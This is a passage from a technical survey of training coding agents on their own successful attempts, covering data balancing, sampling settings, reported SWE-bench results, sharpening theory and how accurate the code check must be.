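and training pushes up the average logarithm of the pass rate. A small improvement on the task at 0.2 then counts 4.5 times as much as an equal improvement on the task at 0.9. Balancing the data therefore changes the objective. With a finite number of samples N, according to *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026), averaging over successes follows the gradient of a weighted sum of pass@1, pass@2 and so on up to pass@N, which also favours tasks with rare successes.

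Davis and Recht see no general reason to prefer the logarithm. A model flexible enough to solve every task would reach the same end point under either objective. The case for balancing is practical, because training is short and a ninth solution to an easy task probably improves the model less than a second solution to a hard one.

Rejection sampling can bias training data heavily toward easier problems. Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *DART-Math*, examined a widely used set of mathematics solutions generated this way and found no new solution for 51.1% of the hardest problems. Problems at the hardest level were the largest group in the original problem set but accounted for only 10.5% of the generated solutions.

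Tong and colleagues corrected this by sampling more. In one version they sampled until each problem had 40 correct solutions, and in another they collected more solutions for harder problems, up to 192, with a limit on attempts in both cases. Models trained on these datasets did better than models trained on the same number of examples, about 590,000, from ordinary rejection sampling. However, one model wrote the solutions and the researchers trained others on them, so this is evidence about distillation more than about self-training. The extra sampling also takes a lot of compute. In the running example, the agent would need about 45 attempts at the second task to match its nine passes on the first, and no number of attempts would be enough for the third.

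A cap is cheaper, because it discards surplus solutions to easy tasks instead of looking for more solutions to hard ones. A cap of two changes the running example as follows:

| Pass rate | Passes in ten attempts | Share of data, no cap | Share of data, cap of two | Pass rate after a perfect fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9 | 82% | 50% | 1 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 18% | 50% | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0 |

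The price is a smaller dataset, here 4 trajectories instead of 11. Singh and colleagues allowed ten solutions per problem. Pan and colleagues compared several caps for a coding agent, a 7-billion-parameter model in the MoatlessTools scaffold, after it had made 30 attempts at each of 230 relatively easy tasks:

| Cap per task | Training trajectories | SWE-bench Lite |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 7.0% |
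| 1 | 36 | 9.0% |
| 2 | 62 | 9.7% |
| 3 | 82 | 7.7% |
| None | 172 | 9.3% |

The trajectory counts imply that the agent solved only 36 of the tasks at least once, and that 20 of those supplied 150 of the 172 trajectories. A cap of two trajectories per task gave the best score, but the evidence for it is weak. It beat no cap by only one task on a 300-task benchmark, and the dip at a cap of three has no obvious explanation other than chance. The clearer benefit is faster training, since a cap of two matched the full dataset with about a third of the trajectories.

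### How to sample

A higher temperature gives more varied attempts, but fewer of them pass. Yuan and colleagues measured this with a 33-billion-parameter model that made 100 attempts at each training question. At 0.7, the model averaged 88.7 correct attempts per question but only 2.78 distinct solutions, meaning solutions that used different equations. At 1.0, it averaged 82.4 correct attempts and 4.77 distinct solutions. Training on the samples taken at 0.7 did not improve the model, which the researchers attribute to the lack of variety. Singh and colleagues also used 0.7, while Pan and colleagues used 1.0 for the MoatlessTools agent. As with unchecked samples, a low temperature also shifts the training target, in this case towards the agent's most common successful approach.

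More attempts per task mainly help with hard tasks. An agent that solves a task 5% of the time has a 40% chance of at least one pass in ten attempts and a 79% chance in 30. On tasks it already solves, the returns shrink quickly. For LLaMA-7B, going from one attempt to 100 raised the number of distinct solutions per question only from 1.17 to 5.25. Coding agents usually make far fewer attempts because each one takes many turns. Golubev and colleagues ran ten attempts at each of 7,249 tasks, and about 9% of the attempts passed, which left 6,548 trajectories.

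Developers can also run more rounds instead of sampling more attempts per round. In Singh and colleagues' mathematics experiment, the model scored 40.3% after one round with three times the usual number of solutions, and 41.9% after three ordinary rounds. Later rounds sample from a better model, which may find solutions the first model would rarely reach.

### Which passes and which turns to keep

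When a task had more successful attempts than the cap allowed, Pan and colleagues kept those with the fewest turns. Short trajectories take less compute to train on, fit more easily into the model's context window and probably contain fewer mistakes. But an agent trained on them may learn to skip useful work, such as testing its own repair. The researchers did not test the effect of this rule separately.

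Yuan and colleagues selected for variety instead, keeping one solution for each distinct list of equations. Three of their four models did better when trained on this selection than on all the correct solutions, and training took much less time. For coding agents, there is no equally simple test of whether two repairs are really different.

A passing trajectory can still contain mistakes, and filtering does little to remove the ones the agent recovers from. Suppose the agent writes a malformed command in 10% of its attempts at the second task, and that this lowers its chance of success only from 0.20 to 0.18. By Russo's formula, about 9% of the successful attempts will still contain a malformed command.

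Golubev and colleagues used masking to exclude from the loss every turn in which the agent's command caused a formatting error. The faulty command and the error message stay in the context, so the agent can still learn to recover from the mistake without learning to make it. This suited their model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, whose main weakness was badly formatted commands. Errors of judgement, such as editing the wrong file, would be harder to mask because no error message marks them.

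### Where each round starts

Each round can train either the latest model or the original one on the newest data. Zelikman and colleagues retrained the original to avoid overfitting. Singh and colleagues compared the two options on programming problems and found similar scores on the kind of problem used for training. However, models retrained from the original did substantially better on HumanEval, a separate set of short programming problems. Retraining from the original stops errors and lost variety from earlier rounds building up in the model's parameters, though they can still reach it through the data.

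Many developers also keep a pool of trusted examples in every round, as Yuan and colleagues did with the human solutions. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier is the Curriculum*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model to write small video games, starting from 111 reference projects. In each round they added the model's own projects that launched without errors to the training data and retrained from the base model. The model's first batch of 67 projects covered only 48 of the 111 training tasks, so without the reference projects more than half of the tasks would have been missing from the data.

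Trusted examples bring in outside information, but adding copies of them doesn't replace adding new solutions. When Zhou and colleagues added 67 of the model's own projects to the training data, the share of projects that launched cleanly on 25 unseen tasks rose from 8.8% to 13.6%. When they instead added 67 exact copies of reference projects, the share fell from 8.8% to 5.6%.

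## How much have coding agents gained from their own successful attempts?

In published experiments, the effect of filtered behaviour cloning on coding agents' scores has ranged from a gain of nine percentage points to a loss of almost seven. The agent that gained the most had often failed because it wrote badly formatted commands. Agents that already used their tools competently gained at most three points, which is hard to distinguish from chance on benchmarks of 300 or 500 tasks. There are few such experiments, and most changed something else at the same time.

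### A weak start

Golubev and colleagues measured the clearest gain in August 2025. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct for a single pass on 6,548 of its own successful trajectories and none from any other model. Its pass@1 on SWE-bench Verified rose from 11.4% to 20.5%. Each score is an average over ten runs with a standard error below half a point, so chance can't explain the difference. Memorisation probably can't either, because the agent improved by a similar amount on newer tasks it had not trained on, from 14.5% to 22.5% on the May tasks and from 14.6% to 21.0% on the June tasks.

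The researchers attribute the gain to the agent learning to interact correctly with its environment. Small mistakes in these interactions add up over many turns. If every command had a 5% chance of containing a formatting error that ruins the attempt, only 21% of 30-turn attempts would avoid one. If training cut the chance to 1%, 74% would. Real agents recover from some of their errors, so the true effect is smaller, but fixing this problem can still help an agent solve many more tasks without making it a better programmer.

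Pass@10 also rose, from 31.0% to 43.0%, so the agent improved on more than the tasks it already solved occasionally. Fewer formatting errors could explain this gain too, since such errors can spoil all ten attempts at a long task. The researchers switched to reinforcement learning after this one round, so the effect of a second round is unknown.

Meta used a similar stage for a similar reason when it built CWM, an open-weight coding model. According to *CWM* (2025), early versions couldn't work for long without format errors because the format of the agent's traces was completely new to them. Over three rounds, Meta trained a version of the model with reinforcement learning, sampled attempts from it, and added the best ones to the data for an earlier fine-tuning stage. It favoured long attempts that passed all the hidden tests with no tool errors, whereas Pan and colleagues preferred short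 ones. Meta credits the process with better formatting and significantly better software engineering, both before and after reinforcement learning. But reinforcement learning had already improved the model that produced these attempts, so the gains can't be due to filtering alone.

Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *MedAgentGym*, also found that most of the benefit came early. Their agents write code for medical tasks, such as querying patient records. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, whose average score started at about 17%, on 1,000 of its own successful trajectories. They then ran two rounds of direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour a successful attempt over a failed one at the same task. The fine-tuning brought a large improvement and the later rounds smaller ones. The researchers attribute this to the model having less left to explore as the remaining tasks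 get harder.

This is weak evidence about repeated filtered cloning because the method changed from plain fine-tuning to preference optimisation after the first step. A second round of plain fine-tuning might have done better or worse. The experiment also relied partly on a teacher, since a trained scorer ranked the attempts and its training data included trajectories from GPT-4.1 mini.

### More patches, few more repairs

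Pan and colleagues' experiments in the MoatlessTools scaffold, first published in December 2024, show in more detail what an agent learns from its successes. They ran two rounds without a teacher on the same 230 easy tasks as in their comparison of caps, with a cap of two successes per task and again with 30 attempts per task in each round.

On SWE-bench Lite, the 7-billion-parameter model improved from 7.0% to 9.0% after one round of training and 10.0% after two. The 32-billion-parameter model improved from 19.0% to 19.7% in the first round and stayed there in the second. These are gains of nine and two tasks out of 300. Neither is clearly larger than chance could produce, and another first-round run of the smaller model, from the comparison of caps, scored 9.7% instead of 9.0%.

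A different measure changed much more. An attempt produces an empty patch if the agent finishes without editing any code, in which case it can't have fixed the bug. Dividing the share of tasks solved by the share of attempts with an edit gives a rough success rate for the patches themselves:

| Model | Stage | Empty patches | Tasks solved | Solved, among attempts with an edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
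| 7B | Before training | 56.3% | 7.0% | 16.0% |
| 7B | Round 1 | 29.0% | 9.0% | 12.7% |
| 7B | Round 2 | 23.3% | 10.0% | 13.0% |
| 32B | Before training | 24.3% | 19.0% | 25.1% |
| 32B | Round 1 | 18.3% | 19.7% | 24.1% |
| 32B | Round 2 | 9.7% | 19.7% | 21.8% |

After two rounds, the larger model edited code in about 44 more of the 300 tasks than before but solved only two more. The smaller model edited code in 99 more tasks and solved nine more. Both models' patches became slightly less likely to work on average. This suggests that the agents mainly learned to submit a patch instead of giving up. They didn't necessarily get worse at writing patches, because the tasks they used to give up on are probably harder than the rest.

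Pan and colleagues attribute the larger model's plateau to the narrow set of actions that MoatlessTools allows and to the training method. To save compute, they used LoRA for the larger model but not the smaller one. LoRA trains a small number of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed, which may have limited how much the model could learn. The trained 32-billion-parameter model solved 26.3% of the tasks when a separate scorer chose the best of eight attempts, so lack of ability was not the only limit.

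### An agent that got worse

The same researchers had a worse result in OpenHands. Their 32-billion-parameter agent solved 15.3% of SWE-bench Lite after training on the 491 trajectories from GPT-4o and Claude. It then made six attempts at each SWE-Gym task, about 14,600 in total, and 868 passed. The researchers started again from the base model and trained it on these 868 trajectories and the original 491. The new agent solved only 8.7% of SWE-bench Lite, or about 26 tasks instead of 46.

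This drop is more than twice the sampling error for two such scores, so it is probably real, although it comes from one training run. The larger dataset is unlikely to be the cause, because the agent kept improving as the researchers increased the number of teacher trajectories up to the full 491. The drop probably came from something about the agent's own trajectories, or from mixing them with the teachers'.

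There are several possible explanations. The researchers describe capping the number of trajectories per task only for the MoatlessTools experiments, so easy tasks may have filled much of the data here. They sampled at a temperature of 0.5, which favours the agent's most common solutions. The agent also repeated the same action three times in a row in 18.1% of its attempts on SWE-bench Lite. Some of its successful trajectories presumably contain such loops, and fine-tuning would teach the base model to imitate them. The agent produced 64% of the new training data, so the base model would have learned a lot from its habits.

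Pan and colleagues suggest that a stronger base model or a more advanced method, such as reinforcement learning, might succeed where the OpenHands experiment failed. The MoatlessTools experiments, which did no harm, differed from it in almost every respect that might matter: they used shorter and easier tasks, a higher temperature, more attempts per task, a cap and no teacher data. Nobody seems to have repeated the OpenHands experiment while changing these features one at a time.

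### Stronger starting points

Wang, Li and colleagues tested filtered cloning on stronger agents in *Hindsight Hint Distillation* (May 2026), as a baseline for their own method. They first fine-tuned the base versions of Qwen2.5-72B and GLM-4.5-Air on successful trajectories from Kimi K2 to teach them to work in OpenHands. In each of three rounds, each agent then made two attempts at every SWE-Gym task and trained on the attempts that passed. On SWE-bench Verified, the Qwen agent rose from 43.0% to 44.0% and the GLM agent from 35.2% to 38.0%.

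The researchers kept the best of three checkpoints for each method, which inflates the result if they chose by benchmark score. The standard errors that Golubev and colleagues give for agents scoring about 40% imply that a single run's score on this benchmark typically varies by about 1.5 points. The best of three equally good checkpoints would then score about 1.3 points above their average by chance, which is more than the Qwen agent gained. The GLM agent's gain is more likely to be real, but a single run on 500 tasks isn't enough to confirm it.

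However, the set-up may have limited the gains from filtered cloning. With only two attempts, an agent has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once on a task that it solves 5% of the time. Kimi K2's trajectories also came from the same SWE-Gym tasks that the agents later practised on, so the agents had already seen successful solutions to some of them. Poor training settings are a less likely explanation, because Wang and colleagues chose the learning rates that worked best for filtered cloning. Their own method, which gives the agent hints based on known solutions, reached 51.2% and 42.0% with the same settings.

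Models that started with even higher scores have gained about as little. In the *daVinci-Agency* experiment, filtered self-training raised GLM-4.6's score on SWE-bench Verified by only one point, from 60.8%.

A more recent experiment initially appears much more successful. In *Self-Evolving Coding Agents via Harness-Policy Optimization*, Wei, Yao and colleagues (2026) alternated between improving an agent's scaffold and its model. Claude Opus 4.8 studied the agent's failures and proposed scaffold changes, and the researchers then trained the model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, to work in the new scaffold. When they trained it on its own successful trajectories, the agent's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 61.0% to 70.5% over two rounds.

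Most of this gain came from the scaffold. When Opus 4.8 improved the scaffold without any training of the model, the agent reached 69.1%. That leaves at most 1.4 points for the training, less than the standard deviation of 1.9 points across three runs of the agent with the untrained model. Even this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training, because the two agents ended up with different scaffolds. The experiment also doesn't show how much the model would have gained from its own successes in the original scaffold.

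### Is reliable tool use the main thing agents learn?

These results suggest that training on its own successes greatly improves how reliably an agent uses its tools, but improves the quality of its repairs much less. The two Qwen2.5 models with 72 billion parameters come closest to a controlled comparison. The one that began with badly formatted commands gained 9.1 points, while the one that had already learned to use its scaffold from Kimi K2 gained one point.

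The two experiments differed in more than tool use. Golubev and colleagues also had three times as many tasks, collected about five times as many attempts, and used an agent with more room to improve. If they had sampled only two attempts per task, or if Wang and colleagues had sampled ten, the gap might have been much smaller. A better test would be to run several rounds on one model, with many attempts in each, and count formatting errors and failed repairs separately after every round.

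The pattern has exceptions. When Pan and colleagues' OpenHands agent began to train on its own successes, it still had basic problems, such as getting stuck in loops and often leaving the code unchanged. Easy gains should have been available, but its score fell. Poor tool use may therefore make a large gain possible without making it likely. Outside repository work, Zhou and colleagues' model improved steadily at writing small video games over several rounds, but its score started very low and the check only required a game to launch without errors.

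*Terminal-RSI* (2026) may be a more serious exception. It trained a 27-billion-parameter terminal agent in alternating stages of "self-rewrite", which uses verified rewriting, and "policy-refine". The second self-rewrite stage came after one full stage of each kind, by which time the agent should have known how to use a terminal. That stage still added 9.0 points on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and 6.5 on Terminal-Bench Hard, but only 0.7 and 0.8 points on the newer Terminal-Bench 3.0 and 4.0. By the end of training, the agent scored 86.5% on version 2.1 but only 19.8% on version 4.0, about the same as Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash (19.7%). Self-rewriting goes beyond plain filtered cloning, so plain cloning may not produce the same late gains. The results do show that training on self-made data can still improve an agent at a late stage, at least on some kinds of task.

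Filtered cloning may leave some of the useful information in an agent's attempts unused. In *Shockingly Simple Self-retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL*, Light, Cui and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3.5-4B write an explanation of each of its attempts, whether or not it had succeeded. They then fine-tuned the model on the explanations alone, so it never trained directly on the actions. Its score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 44.2% to 49.2%. Wang and colleagues' Qwen agent started from a similar score but gained only one point by imitating its successes. The comparison is only suggestive because the models and tasks differ, and Light and colleagues had used test results to select tasks that their model solved only some of the time.

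The table compares the experiments that report scores before and after training on an agent's own successes. All scores are percentages of tasks solved.

| Experiment | Starting agent | Training data | Benchmark | Score | Main complication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues, December 2024 | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B in MoatlessTools | Own successes, two rounds | SWE-bench Lite | 7.0 → 10.0 | Gain of only nine tasks |
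| Pan and colleagues, December 2024 | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B in MoatlessTools | Own successes, two rounds | SWE-bench Lite | 19.0 → 19.7 | Trained with LoRA |
| Pan and colleagues, December 2024 | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B in OpenHands, after teacher data | 868 own successes and 491 from teachers | SWE-bench Lite | 15.3 → 8.7 | Retrained from the base model on mixed data |
| Golubev and colleagues, August 2025 | Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 6,548 own successes, one round | SWE-bench Verified | 11.4 → 20.5 | Many early failures due to formatting |
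| *daVinci-Agency*, February 2026 | GLM-4.6 | Own filtered trajectories | SWE-bench Verified | 60.8 → 61.8 | Filter used known human patches |
| Wang and colleagues, May 2026 | Qwen2.5-72B, after teacher data | Own successes, three rounds | SWE-bench Verified | 43.0 → 44.0 | Best of three checkpoints |
| Wang and colleagues, May 2026 | GLM-4.5-Air, after teacher data | Own successes, three rounds | SWE-bench Verified | 35.2 → 38.0 | Best of three checkpoints |
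| Wei and colleagues, October 2026 | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B with an improved scaffold | Own successes, two rounds | SWE-bench Verified | 69.1 → 70.5 | Compares agents with different scaffolds |

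## Why do the gains stall?

Wang and colleagues trained a Qwen agent on its own successes for three rounds, and its score rose by only one point. Possible causes include tasks that the agent never solves, long tasks on which it rarely succeeds, successful attempts that are poor examples to learn from, and a loss of variety in its output. These causes can act together, and no experiment seems to have measured how much each one matters for a coding agent. Researchers also disagree about whether this kind of training can give a model new abilities or only makes it more reliable at what it could already do.

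### Tasks that the agent never solves

A task adds nothing to the training data if every attempt at it fails. Zhou and colleagues had a 4-billion-parameter model make eight attempts at each of 1,500 introductory programming problems. Only 527 of the problems had an attempt that passed every test, so the training data left out the other 65%, which were presumably the ones the model could have learned the most from.

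The number of unsolved tasks can shrink if what the model learns from solved tasks carries over to the rest. In Zhou and colleagues' game-writing experiment, the model had working projects of its own for 48 of the 111 training tasks in the first round, 77 in the second and 101 in the third. Unsolved tasks therefore stall the training only if they require something the model can't learn from the solved ones.

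### Tasks with many steps

Suppose a task takes 100 steps and any mistake ruins the attempt. An agent that gets each step right 98% of the time succeeds in 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 13%, of its attempts. At 95% per step, it succeeds in 0.6%. Wang and colleagues' agents typically needed nearly 100 turns per task and made two attempts at each task per round. At a 0.6% success rate, two attempts have about a 1% chance of producing a success to train on.

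The filter also discards many of the agent's correct steps. If each step has a 95% chance of being correct, a failed attempt contains about 18 correct steps on average before its first mistake. For every successful attempt of 100 steps, the filter discards roughly 3,000 correct steps from failed attempts.

Real agents recover from many mistakes, so these figures are too pessimistic. The problem should also ease as the agent becomes more reliable, because going from 95% to 98% reliability per step produces 22 times as many successes. Task length therefore explains a slow start better than a stall after early progress, unless imitation doesn't fix the remaining mistakes.

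### Successes that set a bad example

Wang and colleagues argue that a passing attempt on a hard task may have succeeded through inefficient trial and error or "coincidental reasoning". They had Gemini 2.5 Flash compare pairs of successful attempts at the same tasks. In each pair, one came from ordinary sampling and the other from an agent that had received a hint. Gemini chose the hinted attempt's reasoning as better more than half the time. Attempts that pass the same tests can differ in quality, at least as judged by another model, but this doesn't show that the worse ones caused the stall.

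Better evidence comes from an artificial task in which researchers could check every step. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a small model from scratch on rules for rewriting strings of letters, such as replacing "dff" with "b". The model then had to reduce a long string to a given letter. The automatic check covered only the format and the final letter, so an attempt could pass even if it included an invalid rewrite.

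Filtered cloning improved the model quickly and then levelled off. Reinforcement learning, which also uses the failed attempts, started more slowly but kept improving after that point. The model trained by filtered cloning also made far more invalid rewrites, which is consistent with its having copied them from successful attempts. A repository's tests would catch many invalid edits, but they wouldn't penalise an agent for searching the wrong files or running useless commands.

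### More reliable on fewer tasks

Training can raise an agent's average score while reducing the number of tasks it can solve. Suppose that an agent solves one task in half of its attempts and another in 5% of them, and that training changes these rates to 95% and zero:

| Attempts per task (k) | Pass@k before | Pass@k after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
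| 8 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 64 | 0.98 | 0.50 |

The trained agent does better with one or two attempts, but the original overtakes it at three. With 64 attempts, the original almost always solves both tasks, while the trained agent can solve only one.

Real training can cause this because all tasks share the same parameters, whereas perfect filtering would raise both success rates to 1. With ten attempts per task, the agent has a 60% chance of failing every attempt at the second task. All the training data would then come from the first task, and the agent could learn habits that don't suit the second. Once the second task's success rate reaches zero, it can't supply data in later rounds either. The bias towards easy tasks makes this more likely.

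Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models trained with reinforcement learning to the models they started from. In mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, the trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models generally overtook them within tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, an original 32-billion-parameter model led its trained version by about nine points at 128 attempts.

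The researchers also tracked Qwen2.5-7B as it trained on 2,000 competition mathematics problems, and tested it on 821 others:

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Test problems, pass@1 | Test problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

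The first 150 steps brought most of the pass@1 gain on the test problems and barely changed coverage. After that, pass@1 rose by another 16.4 points on the training problems but only 3.2 on the test problems, while coverage of the test problems fell by 4.4 points. The later steps mostly made the model more reliable on problems it had practised. This may also cause stalls in coding agents, which often train on the same few thousand tasks in every round.

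The programming results show that a trained model can solve a few new problems and still solve fewer overall. In one block of about 50 LiveCodeBench problems, the original model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20. The trained model solved one problem that the original had missed, but failed four that the original had solved. Lucky guesses can't explain much of the original model's score, because a program has to pass all the tests.

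Reduced randomness is only part of the explanation. When Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its output was as varied as the original's, its coverage improved slightly but stayed below the original's. These models all answered in a single turn, but the researchers suggest that agents which interact with an environment over many turns might escape the limit.

### A direct test of self-training

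Strozzi (2026) tested filtered cloning itself in *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound*. Strozzi calls the effect of training "compounding" if the gains accelerate from round to round, or if the trained model, at its usual number of attempts, does better than the original can with many more. Otherwise, the effect is called "amplification".

Qwen3-4B saw two examples of a text transformation and had to write a short program that performed it. An interpreter checked each program exactly, on further examples as well as the two shown, so neither a teacher nor a faulty check could affect the result. The model went through two rounds of training, each on its newest correct programs only. Some of the hard tasks used longer programs than any in its training. One run gave these percentages of solved tasks, out of 200 at each level:

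| Tasks | Attempts | Original | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1 | 25.5 | 36.0 | 38.0 |
| Easy | 8 | 46.0 | 51.5 | 53.0 |
| Easy | 64 | 68.0 | – | 61.5 |
| Hard | 1 | 22.5 | 32.5 | 33.0 |
| Hard | 8 | 38.0 | 42.0 | 46.0 |
| Hard | 64 | 57.5 | – | 52.5 |

Averaged over four training runs, the gain with eight attempts per task shrank from 7.2 points in the first round to 1.9 in the second on easy tasks, and from 5.1 to 2.8 on hard ones. With 64 attempts, the original model did better than the trained ones in all four runs, on both easy and hard tasks. Yet the training data became more varied, going from 2.79 to 4.05 distinct correct programs per solved task. Developers who look only at the variety of their training data could miss a drop in how many tasks the model can solve with many attempts.

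This is good evidence that filtered cloning can narrow a model even when the check is perfect. It is weaker evidence that self-training can never compound, since it covers only two rounds with one small model and a toy language. A model could also keep learning new things at a slowing rate, so acceleration is a demanding standard. And coverage could fall overall even if the model learned to solve a few tasks that the original couldn't.

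Some coding experiments have found the opposite. Golubev and colleagues' agent improved with training whether it had one attempt or ten. Given 32 attempts per task, Zhou and colleagues' game-writing model succeeded at least once on 84% of unseen tasks before training under a strict check, and on all of them afterward. Both models made frequent simple errors before training, so they may have had room to become more reliable on nearly every task. The original game-writing model can't overtake the trained one with more attempts, because the trained one already succeeds on every test task. Ten attempts are too few to rule out that Golubev and colleagues' original agent would overtake the trained one if both had more.

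### The theory of sharpening

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, explain how a model could improve without new information. A model can contain a good answer that it rarely produces. Suppose it starts an answer with A 60% of the time and then chooses evenly among three continuations, so each full answer starting with A has a probability of 20%. It starts with B the other 40% of the time and always continues the same way, so that full answer has a probability of 40%. Picking the most likely token at each step leads to an answer that starts with A, although the most likely full answer starts with B.

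Sharpening means training the model to give the answer that it already rates highest. In the simplest version, the rating is the probability that the original model π assigns to the whole answer. Let y*(x) be the likeliest answer to the prompt x. A new model π̂ counts as sharpened, with tolerances ε and δ, if

$$\Pr_x\left[\hat\pi(y^*(x)\mid x)\ge 1-\delta\right]\ge 1-\epsilon$$

In words, it gives the original's favourite answer at least 1 − δ of the time on all but a fraction ε of prompts. The cost of getting there depends on how rarely the original model produces those answers, which the theory measures with a coverage coefficient:

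$$C=\mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{\pi(y^*(x)\mid x)}\right]$$

For three prompts whose best answers have probabilities of 0.5, 0.05 and 0.006, C is about 63, and the third prompt accounts for most of it. Huang and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any method that only samples answers and uses their probabilities needs a number of samples roughly proportional to C/ε². Sampling many answers, keeping the most likely one and fine-tuning on it comes close to this minimum. The proof assumes that the new model can represent the result of that selection.

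In theory, reinforcement learning designed to explore unlikely answers can avoid the dependence on C if the set of possible models has enough structure and the best answer is clearly likelier than the runner-up. In a simplified class of models, this gives an exponential improvement. But even then, the model only learns the answer the original model already rated highest, so sharpening stops producing gains once it has learned that answer.

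In the experiments, Phi-3.5-Mini wrote 50 answers to each math problem, then trained on the most likely one. Its accuracy rose by 19% relative to picking the most likely token at each step. The gain was only 2% on grade-school problems, where an answer's probability was a poorer guide to whether it was correct.

The theory doesn't directly cover an agent that learns from test results, because an answer can pass the tests even when the model assigns it a low probability. But the same reciprocal still matters, because an agent needs 1/P attempts on average to succeed once on a task with pass rate P. The tasks it could learn the most from therefore take the most attempts.

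### Evidence of new abilities

Some researchers think earlier experiments stopped too soon. As Strozzi recounts, a 2025 study called ProRL ran reinforcement learning for much longer and on a wide range of tasks. The trained model had higher pass@k at every number of attempts and solved some problems that the original model never had. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) describes a smaller case in which another 2,000 steps, after training seemed to have reached a plateau, raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8% when answers were graded without regard to format. But the paper also examined 29 grade-school problems that another model had got right only after training, and the original version of that model solved all of them within 64 attempts.

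*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) started from a harder case, a family of synthetic puzzles that Qwen3-4B never fully solved in 128 attempts per puzzle. After several stages of reinforcement learning, the model solved all 100 test puzzles. If the original model made 128 attempts at each of these, it failed all 12,800 times, so its average success rate was probably below one in 4,000.

Abdulsalam and colleagues show how a model can build such an ability from parts. Their harder string tasks needed more single steps than fit in the 256-token output limit. On the two hardest levels, the original model solved none of 32 problems in 1,024 attempts each. After reinforcement learning taught it to combine several steps into one, it could solve such problems within 16 attempts. Qwen3-4B learned similar shortcuts for simplifying logic circuits, and correctly applied one that its training had never required.

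The original models might have solved many of these problems with a longer output limit, since they could already do the individual steps. Whether the shortcuts count as a new ability therefore depends partly on that limit. Coding agents also have length limits, so learning to do the same work in fewer steps could let them complete tasks they now leave unfinished.

The evidence for agents that use tools is thinner. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer questions with a search tool. On 100 questions that required one search to build on another, the original model solved 77 at least once in 64 attempts, and the trained agent solved 81. The trained agent solved five questions that the original had missed and missed one that the original had solved. The researchers conclude that training expanded what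 the agent can do, but if training had no effect, six changes would still split at least this unevenly about 22% of the time. On 100 mathematics problems outside the training, the trained agent gained three and lost three.

### When is a rare success an ability?

Raising a very low success rate can, for practical purposes, give an agent a new ability. Suppose training raises an agent's success rate on a task from one in a thousand to one in two. The original agent could already solve the task, but a user would need about 690 attempts for an even chance of at least one success. At 19,000 tokens per attempt, that is about 13 million tokens, and the user would also need a way to recognise the correct patch.

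The opposite view has a problem if it allows unlimited attempts, because even random tokens would eventually produce a correct answer. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this and therefore limit their comparison to realistic numbers of attempts. "New ability" only has a useful meaning relative to such a limit.

The limit that matters for self-training is the number of attempts per task in each round. With ten attempts, an agent has about a 1% chance of succeeding at least once on a task it solves one time in a thousand, and it almost always succeeds at least once on a task it solves half the time. Becoming more reliable on tasks it has already solved therefore gives it little new training material. It gains much more if the improvement carries over to tasks that were previously out of reach.

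### Measurements that would separate the positions

If training only makes existing abilities more reliable, the original agent should catch up with the trained one as both get more attempts, and it should be able to solve most of the tasks that the trained agent newly solved. If training adds abilities, the trained agent's lead should persist or grow. To tell these apart, researchers would need to run both agents hundreds of times on tasks that were not in the training data, and publish which tasks each one solved. They could also repeat the original agent's runs to see how many tasks switch between solved and unsolved by chance.

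The original agent should also be tested fairly. If it fails because its commands are badly formatted, it may seem to lack an ability that a small change to its scaffold would reveal. Zhai and colleagues vary both the number of attempts and the number of turns allowed, which shows whether an agent needs more attempts or just more turns to finish. A study of self-training should repeat these measurements after every round and count how many training tasks the agent solves for the first time.

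Compute is an obstacle. At 19,000 tokens per attempt, 256 attempts at each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified would take about 2.4 billion tokens per agent. Pan and colleagues made up to 16 attempts per task and Golubev and colleagues up to ten, which is too few to show whether the curves cross with more attempts. A sample of 50 tasks that the original agent rarely or never solves would take a tenth of the tokens and still test the cases on which the two sides disagree.

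## How good must the check on the code be?

Filtered cloning trains a model to imitate whatever its check accepts, including wrong programs. In the experiments that separate the two kinds of error, accepting wrong programs did much more damage than rejecting correct ones, as long as every task kept some correct solutions. The check has to accept correct attempts more often than wrong ones, but it can make mistakes and doesn't have to run the code.

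### When can a model judge its own work?

The cheapest check is the model itself. It writes several answers to each question, judges them, and trains on the ones it accepts. To measure whether this can help, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, define the generation-verification gap. Let J(f) be the average accuracy of a model f. Let f_g be the same model after a judge g has reweighted its answers to each question, for instance by dropping the ones it rejects. The gap is then

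$$\mathrm{gap}(f,g) = J(f_g) - J(f)$$

In self-training, f and g are the same model. The gap is how much accuracy would rise if training made the model reproduce the reweighted answers exactly.

Suppose that the model answers a question correctly with probability p, and that the judge accepts a share a of the correct answers and a share b of the wrong ones. The accuracy among accepted answers, which is the judge's precision, is

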